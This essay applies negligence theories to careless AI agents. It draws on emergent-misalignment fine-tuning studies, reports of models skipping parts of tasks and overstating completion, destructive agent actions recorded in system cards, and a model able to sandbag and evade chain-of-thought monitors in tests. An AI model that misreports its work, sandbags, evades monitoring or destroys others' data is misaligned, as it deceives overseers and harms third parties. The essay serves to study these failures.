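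Their argument is about decisions affecting different groups, but similar reasoning applies to taking precautions. Suppose an agent checks for a backup whenever the chance that there isn't one, multiplied by the weight it gives to the loss, exceeds the burden of checking. Let the burden be 1 and the chance 5%. If the agent gives the loss a weight of 100, the expected loss is 5 and it checks. If it gives the same loss a weight of 10 because the data belong to someone else, the expected loss is 0.5 and it doesn't check. The agent's conduct can fit this pattern even if it never does the calculation explicitly.

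### The backup test

Researchers could look for such a pattern by giving an agent the server task 100 times from the same starting point, with a third party's data at risk. They would then run the task another 100 times with one change. The folder would now hold the agent's own finished work, and losing it would lower the agent's score. Here are two hypothetical sets of results.

| What is at risk | Agent A skips the check | Agent B skips the check |
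|---|---|---|
| A third party's data | 30 runs of 100 | 30 runs of 100 |
| The agent's own score | 28 runs of 100 | 3 runs of 100 |

Both agents treat the third party equally badly, but only agent B's results suggest that it gives the third party's interests less weight than its own score. If agent B were equally likely to skip the check in both versions, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. Agent A is like a version of King's inconsiderate husband who also keeps missing his own dental appointments. Its gap of two runs could easily be due to chance, although 100 runs of each kind can't rule out a true gap of up to about 15 percentage points in favour of its own score.

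The test also gives evidence about whether a bad will helped to cause a particular lapse, as Rosen requires. If agent B had taken as much care with the third party's data as with its score, it would have skipped the check about 3 times instead of 30. So the probability that any one of the 30 lapses would not have happened with equal care is about 90%. We could only guess at this probability for Nate.

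These results wouldn't rule out that agent A gives too little weight to everyone's data, including its own, just as a driver who doesn't mind dying can be a danger to others. Testing whether it checks more often when the stakes rise would help answer this, as it does with people. Researchers would also have to make the two versions equally easy. If the word "score" reminds agent B to be careful and nothing in the other version does, the reminder may explain the gap.

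### Whether the system registered the risk

On the Awareness view, developers need to sort the 30 lapses by whether the agent was aware of the risk. Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, which developers can read. Suppose the agent wrote in 20 of the 30 runs that there might be no backup and then deleted the folder, and never mentioned backups in the other 10. The 20 lapses look like recklessness and the other 10 like negligence.

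Strict volitionists might still say that the agent is not to blame for any of them, since nobody knows whether AI systems have conscious beliefs about right and wrong. An AI system could more easily meet Levy's later requirement, awareness of the relevant facts. But on either version of volitionism, the 20 runs are evidence about the agent's values, because the agent knew about the risk and went ahead.

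*ConflictBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems act when their interests conflict with people's, uses recorded reasoning in a similar way. Its instructions for judging failed runs distinguish between a system whose highest priority was still to protect people but that wasn't able to, and a competent system that put itself first. They have no obvious place for a system that could have protected people and meant to, but overlooked something, as agent A may have done.

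If the agent didn't register the risk, a volitionist has to trace the fault to people. Suppose the developers ran the backup test, saw the 30 lapses, and released the agent even though they believed they shouldn't. They are to blame for the lost records, as John would be if he had knowingly thrown away the treadmill booklet. But if it never occurred to them to run such a test, the regress argument applies to them too, and they may have an excuse.

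Altehenger and colleagues describe the resulting worry, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. The system can't be responsible, and its makers and users lacked the knowledge or control that would make them responsible, so nobody is responsible for the harm. The Awareness view seems likely to produce more of these gaps than its rivals, because it excuses developers who never thought about a danger as well as those who could not have known of it.

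### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way that humans do. Because much of the law makes liability depend on intention, people might escape liability by handing a task to a machine. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would treat AI systems as agents acting on behalf of the people who use them, and hold those people to objective standards, such as reasonable care, that don't depend on what anyone had in mind.

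Ayres and Balkin draw on two methods that courts already use. Sometimes the law ascribes an intention, as when it treats someone who knew that harm was practically certain as if he had wanted it. They would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. In other cases, such as negligence, the law applies the reasonable-person standard whatever the defendant was thinking. Where a human defendant would be liable only for being reckless or worse, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable conduct from the people who design, maintain and deploy the AI system.

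Ayres and Balkin defend this by looking at why courts ever consider a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the defendant understood that he was frightening people, because people might otherwise hold back lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution.

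Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes for a real person. They compare it with a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, so the designers would be liable if they were negligent in training it, testing it or filtering what it produces. In the backup case, this approach would make the company that used the agent, or the developer, liable if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. They also say that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the program forgot.

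This seems a sensible way to decide who pays, but a presumed intention isn't evidence of a system's values. A court could presume that agents A and B both intended to destroy the third party's records, even though only agent B was much more careful when its own score was at risk. AI systems could also lack human-like intentions and still have stable dispositions to weigh outcomes, which could affect what counts as reasonable care. A developer who had seen agent A's results might add an automatic backup check, whereas one who had seen agent B's should expect trouble wherever the agent's score doesn't depend on other people's interests.

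Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give the system's own conduct a larger role. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think this would achieve the practical effects of making AI systems legal persons without the moral implications. Under their approach, the difference between agents A and B might matter directly to a court, though neither agent would become a defendant.

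### Abilities that the system did not use

On the Capacity view, the agent is at fault if it should and could have checked. AI systems differ most from people in how directly we can test whether they could have. To find out whether Nate could have noticed the child, we would have to replay the same morning many times, with the same tired driver, radio commercial and child. We have only his record on other mornings, when he may have been less tired or the street may have been empty. Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point. An agent built on a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so runs that begin identically can end differently. Agent A made the check in 70 of 100 runs with the same training, instructions and files.

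This partly answers Greenberg's question about which facts to hold fixed when we say that Ann could have seen the stop sign. Researchers can hold everything fixed except an agent's random choices and still find that it often makes the check. They can also measure whether it had a fair opportunity to do so. If agent A skipped the check in 30% of runs on a short task but in 90% of runs when it had hundreds of other files to sort, the extra work would be a partial excuse, like the stress in the stories about Randy.

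A sceptic can reply that if a careful run and a careless one differ only by a random draw, the lapse is a glitch. This is a fair objection to saying that the agent deserves blame for a particular run, but it has less force against the claim that the agent had an ability it didn't use. Still, that ability may not be what capacitarians have in mind. A 70% success rate falls short of Raz's secure competence. Agent B, which makes the check in 97% of runs when its score is at risk, is closer to it. So on Raz's account, an agent may be more clearly responsible for a rare lapse than for a common one, although common lapses do more damage.

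Researchers can also look for abilities that a system never uses unprompted. An agent that skipped the check in all 100 runs might not know how to make it. Researchers could add one sentence asking it to look for a backup. If it then made the check in 99 runs, it already had the ability and needed only the reminder. A similar test would apply to what Clarke calls a failure to use information that one possesses. In one of his cases, Bob lets his young son walk the dog alone, forgetting that it has been aggressive towards other dogs, and the dog bites a neighbour. An agent would make a similar mistake if it read early in the task that the server had no backups, and later deleted the folder without taking that into account.

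People who see only a single incident can't run these tests. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for signs of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with their users' intentions, considers a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent may have had a different objective, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions. The project's classifier labels unclear cases as ordinary errors. *Scheming in the wild* adds that limited ability will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. This is true of things a system can't do, but very able people have lapses too, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla showed. As systems become better able to check their work, an unexplained lapse is more clearly a fault on the Capacity view, but it isn't more clearly a sign of bad values.

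*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to separate errors that a system makes consistently (bias) from errors that vary from run to run (variance). In the textbook calculation, a run counts as 1 if the agent skips the check and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that skips it in 30% of runs has an average squared error of 0.30, of which 0.09 is bias and 0.21 is variance, so 70% of its error is variance. That figure is the same for agents A and B on the third party's data, so B's lapses look just as erratic as A's until we compare them with how B behaves when its own score is at risk. An agent's lapses can be unpredictable in each run even if it systematically takes less care of some people's interests.

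A capacitarian could conclude that agent A is at fault even though nothing suggests that it has bad values. Moral blame would be a further step, since the kind Clarke has in mind includes guilt and resentment. Someone who doubts that these responses make sense towards a program can still say that the agent fell below a standard it could have met.

### How the tests could mislead

An agent's recorded reasoning may omit what drove its conduct. In some of the 10 runs that never mention backups, the agent may have registered the risk without writing it down. An agent might also write a sentence about backups in every run out of habit, without the sentence affecting what it does next. Evidence for the Awareness view is therefore the least reliable of the three. Comparing how often the agent lapses avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself.

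A system may also behave differently in real use. Real tasks are longer and messier than tests, and something about a test may reveal that it is one. If agent B took more care whenever it detected a test, the results might wrongly suggest that it protects everyone's data equally well. Repeating a run 100 times doesn't help if the agent detects the test every time. Even without this problem, researchers would learn little about other situations from 100 runs of one task, however much they learned about that one. The agent also usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so a repeated lapse doesn't show that it ignored a known weakness the way Bernecker's forgetful partner did. To test for that, researchers would have to tell it how often it had lapsed before.

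Finally, training can produce selective care without anything like indifference. Suppose agent B trained on thousands of tasks in which losing its own work lowered its score, but none involving a third party's backups. It may simply have learned to check when a task resembles those it practised on. Altehenger and colleagues would say that a disposition that comes from training can still be a value. They seem right, but we still need to know which disposition the training produced. If agent B became just as careful with other people's data after a few practice tasks about backups, and then took equal care with their money and private messages, it probably lacked practice. If it learned to check for backups but remained careless with the money and messages, and careful with its score, there would be much stronger evidence that it gives other people's interests too little weight.

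## What the evidence on careless AI systems shows

Agents A and B are hypothetical, but researchers have studied how bad work and bad values are connected in real AI systems. In the best-known experiments, they train a model to do bad work and then test how it behaves in other situations.

### Training a model on bad work

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

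Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and then asked every copy 44 test questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers made the model misaligned in every field, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

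Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. This seems to matter for negligence, since inattentive people tend to make subtle mistakes. But obviously wrong answers produced more absurd or satirical replies, which Wang and colleagues set aside as incoherent, so the gap may partly reflect the grading. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes similar experiments with maths, code and medicine, in which subtle errors often led to about as much dishonesty as severe ones.

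One control experiment suggests that the errors alone do not cause broad misalignment. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with users asking for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Giordani compared how the two sets of examples would change a model during training. The changes were often unrelated or even opposed, although the answers in both sets were identical.

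This result fits the Quality-of-will view well. A programmer who gives flawed code to a trusting customer shows disregard for that customer, while writing the same code for a security class shows disregard for no one. The models seem to have picked up something like the attitude that would explain the code. But that attitude isn't carelessness, because the insecure code was deliberately insecure, and Wang and colleagues obtained their wrong answers by telling GPT-4o to give them. Someone who gave thousands of such answers in a row would be a fraud or a saboteur rather than a negligent adviser.

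Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for patterns of activity that became stronger after the training, then artificially strengthened or weakened them to see how the models' behaviour changed. The most influential pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were connected with sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, making the model's behaviour worse more generally because such characters tend to do other bad things too.

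Giordani thinks instead that the extra training wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour. He found that a Qwen model trained on insecure code was about as likely to produce a certain murderous sentence as the version without that earlier training. However, Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, regard the question as open because the rival explanations rest on different models and data.

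### How far the effect reaches

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 openly available models. GPT-4o became misaligned again. They trained each of the other models twice, with different random starting points. Only two, both among the largest models in the study, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

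Small models can become misaligned too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Turner's team trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which seems to have a stronger effect than insecure code.

The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they picked out as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance. Domingues and colleagues tried to measure the effect more carefully, using 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could behave badly in very different ways. Some of the eight, such as hostility to human beings, look like poor regard for others, but some,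 such as making up facts, needn't have anything to do with it, so a rate of "misalignment" doesn't measure how little a model cares about people.

Other details of the training also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once largely because of a difference in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They call the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work had implied.

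Such behaviour can also be harder to remove than it looks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use to prevent it. The methods reduced the bad behaviour, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues, some of them harmless. A model could therefore pass an ordinary test of its values and still have the problem.

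### Why an ordinary lapse is different

These experiments show that training a model to do bad work can give it bad values. If an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup, we have to infer in the other direction, from the bad work to the values. As with drivers, how strong that inference is depends on how often systems with nothing wrong with their values make the same mistake, and even the best models make plenty of mistakes.

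There is also direct evidence that a model can have the habit of writing insecure code without the broader malice. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals during training. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code skill but was not detectably less aligned than a model trained on secure code.

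Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned model's general behaviour recovered while much of its habit of writing insecure code remained. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on good health advice. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.5% after fewer than 150 examples. At the end of the retraining, though, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

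The amount of bad data also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. A few mistakes in otherwise sound training data may therefore do little harm, although the researchers warn that other studies have corrupted models with much smaller amounts. The toxic persona pattern was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

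In the experiment closest to ordinary corner-cutting, models learned to cheat on real programming problems. This did not make them broadly malicious, and they gave no misaligned answers on the 44 test questions, but they became more deceptive in other tasks and more inclined to sabotage oversight. If the same holds for agents at work, repeated corner-cutting should make us more suspicious of an agent's reports than of its attitude to humanity.

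Wang and colleagues could distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by how active the toxic persona pattern was. A developer could look for the same pattern in an agent that had deleted someone's records. Its absence would be some evidence that the agent had not become a villain, but it wouldn't show that the agent had given a third party's data enough weight, because Agent B could fail to do so without resembling a villain.

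### Erratic and systematic failure

If a model's mistakes came from stable bad values, we might expect it to make the same mistakes every time. To measure how much of a model's error is erratic, Hägele and colleagues asked it each question at least 30 times. The questions included science problems, faults in real software and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and two of OpenAI's reasoning models.

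The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the erratic share of its error became. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts at a question reduced the erratic part of the error, as expected from averaging. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

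*The Hot Mess of AI* drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that the paper measures incoherence as the random share of a model's error, so a superhuman system whose tiny errors were almost all random would count as highly incoherent, and a broken one that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critic also thinks most of the results on size show coherence staying the same or improving as models grow. For Google's Gemma models, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the research team accepted that the term "coherence" had confused readers, since the team had studied only whether errors are consistent across attempts, and that some of its writing overstated the implications for alignment.

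*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that that paper's experiments can't support its conclusion, because a hypothesis unrelated to the models would also explain the results. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, erratic errors have at least three causes, each needing a different remedy.

The critics seem right that the measure doesn't show what a system is trying to do, and it doesn't show how much regard the system has for others either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a false belief, but that isn't evidence that it cares too little about anyone. Nor do erratic lapses rule out poor regard, as the case of agent B shows.

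The results are more useful on the Capacity view. In the software tasks, an erratic failure is one that the same model avoided on other attempts, so if more of the failures on long tasks are erratic, the model could have avoided more of them. Similarly, the surgeons who missed the swab while counting instrument movements would often have seen it if they had had less to do.

Hägele and colleagues also mention a limitation. They think their tasks had clear goals, so the models' training had not significantly rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

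### Sloppy work and overstated success

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. He reports that the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or cheated without making it clear. They were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when it was hard to check whether the work was complete. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he adds that agents often fail by not trying hard enough or by giving up.

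Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training because graders rewarded work that looked good when they couldn't easily check whether it was good. He doesn't think the models have a coherent bad goal or intend sabotage. He says he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, but he warns that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI systems.

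The strongest part of Greenblatt's case is that the errors he describes nearly always make the work look better than it is. If the models were merely careless, they should sometimes report failure when they had succeeded, and they should skip easy parts about as often as awkward ones. The husband who forgets his commitments to his wife but never a game of golf provides the same kind of evidence.

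Greenblatt's evidence would be stronger if someone had counted how often the models overstate and understate their success. He relies mostly on his own experience, and an overstated success is easier to remember because it wastes more of a user's time. He acknowledges that he uses the models in unusual ways, often for long periods without supervision, and that it is not always clear whether a failure comes from bad alignment or limited ability. He says Anthropic has described both models in ways that suggest they are very well aligned. He attributes the difference between its descriptions and his experience partly to his unusual tasks, and partly to the company's reliance on its own tests and its internal use of the models.

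He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw will be much rarer within a year, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks that are hard to check. Limited ability could produce the same result, since tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same task under two conditions, telling it in one that an expert will check every step and in the other that nobody will. A lack of ability should affect both conditions equally. An agent that is careful only when it expects an inspection is more like Travis, the taxi driver who drove over a man because nobody was watching.

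### How developers classify destructive acts

AI companies face the same question when their agents destroy something. Their 2026 system cards, which report on the testing of new models, treat destructive acts as a matter of alignment. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists case studies of destructive actions within the card's alignment assessment, next to others on honesty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra similarly includes data loss and unauthorized transactions among its examples of "misaligned and potentially destructive actions".

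Anthropic distinguishes these acts from the pursuit of a hidden agenda. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the company is "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour in early versions came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. Greenblatt reports that Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeagerness". In the later card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals".

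Explaining these acts as "overeagerness" doesn't rule out bad values of an ordinary kind. In Arpaly's terms, an agent that wipes a stranger's records to finish a user's task has no ill will towards the stranger, but it may well lack good will, because it may give the user's goal too much weight and the stranger's interests too little. Anthropic's word "reckless" also doesn't establish whether the agent noticed the risk, so some of these acts may have been negligent.

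Destructive actions by AI systems have become rarer in testing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in a test of destructive actions in live production systems, Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2%, and the final Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. OpenAI reports that Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act destructively in realistic browsing and office settings. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

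A drop like the one Anthropic reported could mean that the newer model gives more weight to other people's interests, is better at spotting danger, or has had more practice at this kind of test. A lower rate also does not guarantee less harm. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. King made a similar point about Nate and Lenny, whose lapses were equally brief but could do different amounts of harm.

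### Whether the agent noticed

On the Awareness view, the most important fact about a lapse is whether the agent had registered the risk. One of Greenblatt's examples shows how hard this can be to establish. He asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and run some further tests, telling it to be thorough and that it was working on its own. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report, and the record of its work usually gave no reason for the omissions.

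When Greenblatt asks a model in this position whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers at once that it didn't. The model may have known all along, which would make its earlier report dishonest. Or the question may have acted as a reminder, leading it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. It would then be more like the father in Hot Car, who would have remembered his daughter immediately if someone had asked where she was. Greenblatt leaves open whether the knowledge was readily available to the model before he asked.

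The agent's response to a warning is more revealing. When another AI system reviews the work and points out a missing part, the agent often makes excuses, such as calling the part future work or blaming a shortage of time that doesn't exist. It responds much better when a human user merely hints that something is missing. Even if the first omission was negligent, leaving the gap after the reviewer pointed it out was not negligence, because the agent knew about it. The agent is also clearly able to fix the problem if it does so for a human but not for a reviewing program.

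Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it would have run out of working memory, and it may have learned that running out is risky. That might excuse its stopping early, much as stress partly excused Randy's forgetting, but it wouldn't excuse a report that implied the work was complete.

Developers would normally try to settle such cases by reading the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this has become harder. The company says in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way.

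OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform, and could sometimes carry out sabotage, without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI has found no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. None of this shows that Astra conceals its reasoning when it makes an ordinary mistake.

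Still, the change matters for anyone who sorts lapses by what the agent wrote. In the backup example, the agent's written reasoning pointed to 20 reckless lapses and 10 negligent ones. If a newer version registers the risk just as often but writes it down only 8 times, the record shows 8 reckless lapses and 22 negligent ones. A developer could easily conclude that the newer agent was less aware of danger, or had better values, when only its writing habits had changed. The lack of a written mention would be even weaker evidence than before that the agent had missed the risk.

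OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways of examining models beyond reading their reasoning. The internal patterns that Wang and colleagues studied are one possibility. The toxic persona pattern became more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, even though that model passed the main test of misalignment. But Wang and colleagues knew which bad behaviour they were looking for, and they compared each model with a copy from just before a short period of extra training. To find out whether an agent had noticed that a particular folder might have no backup, researchers would have to identify a single thought about a single risk rather than a general change of character.
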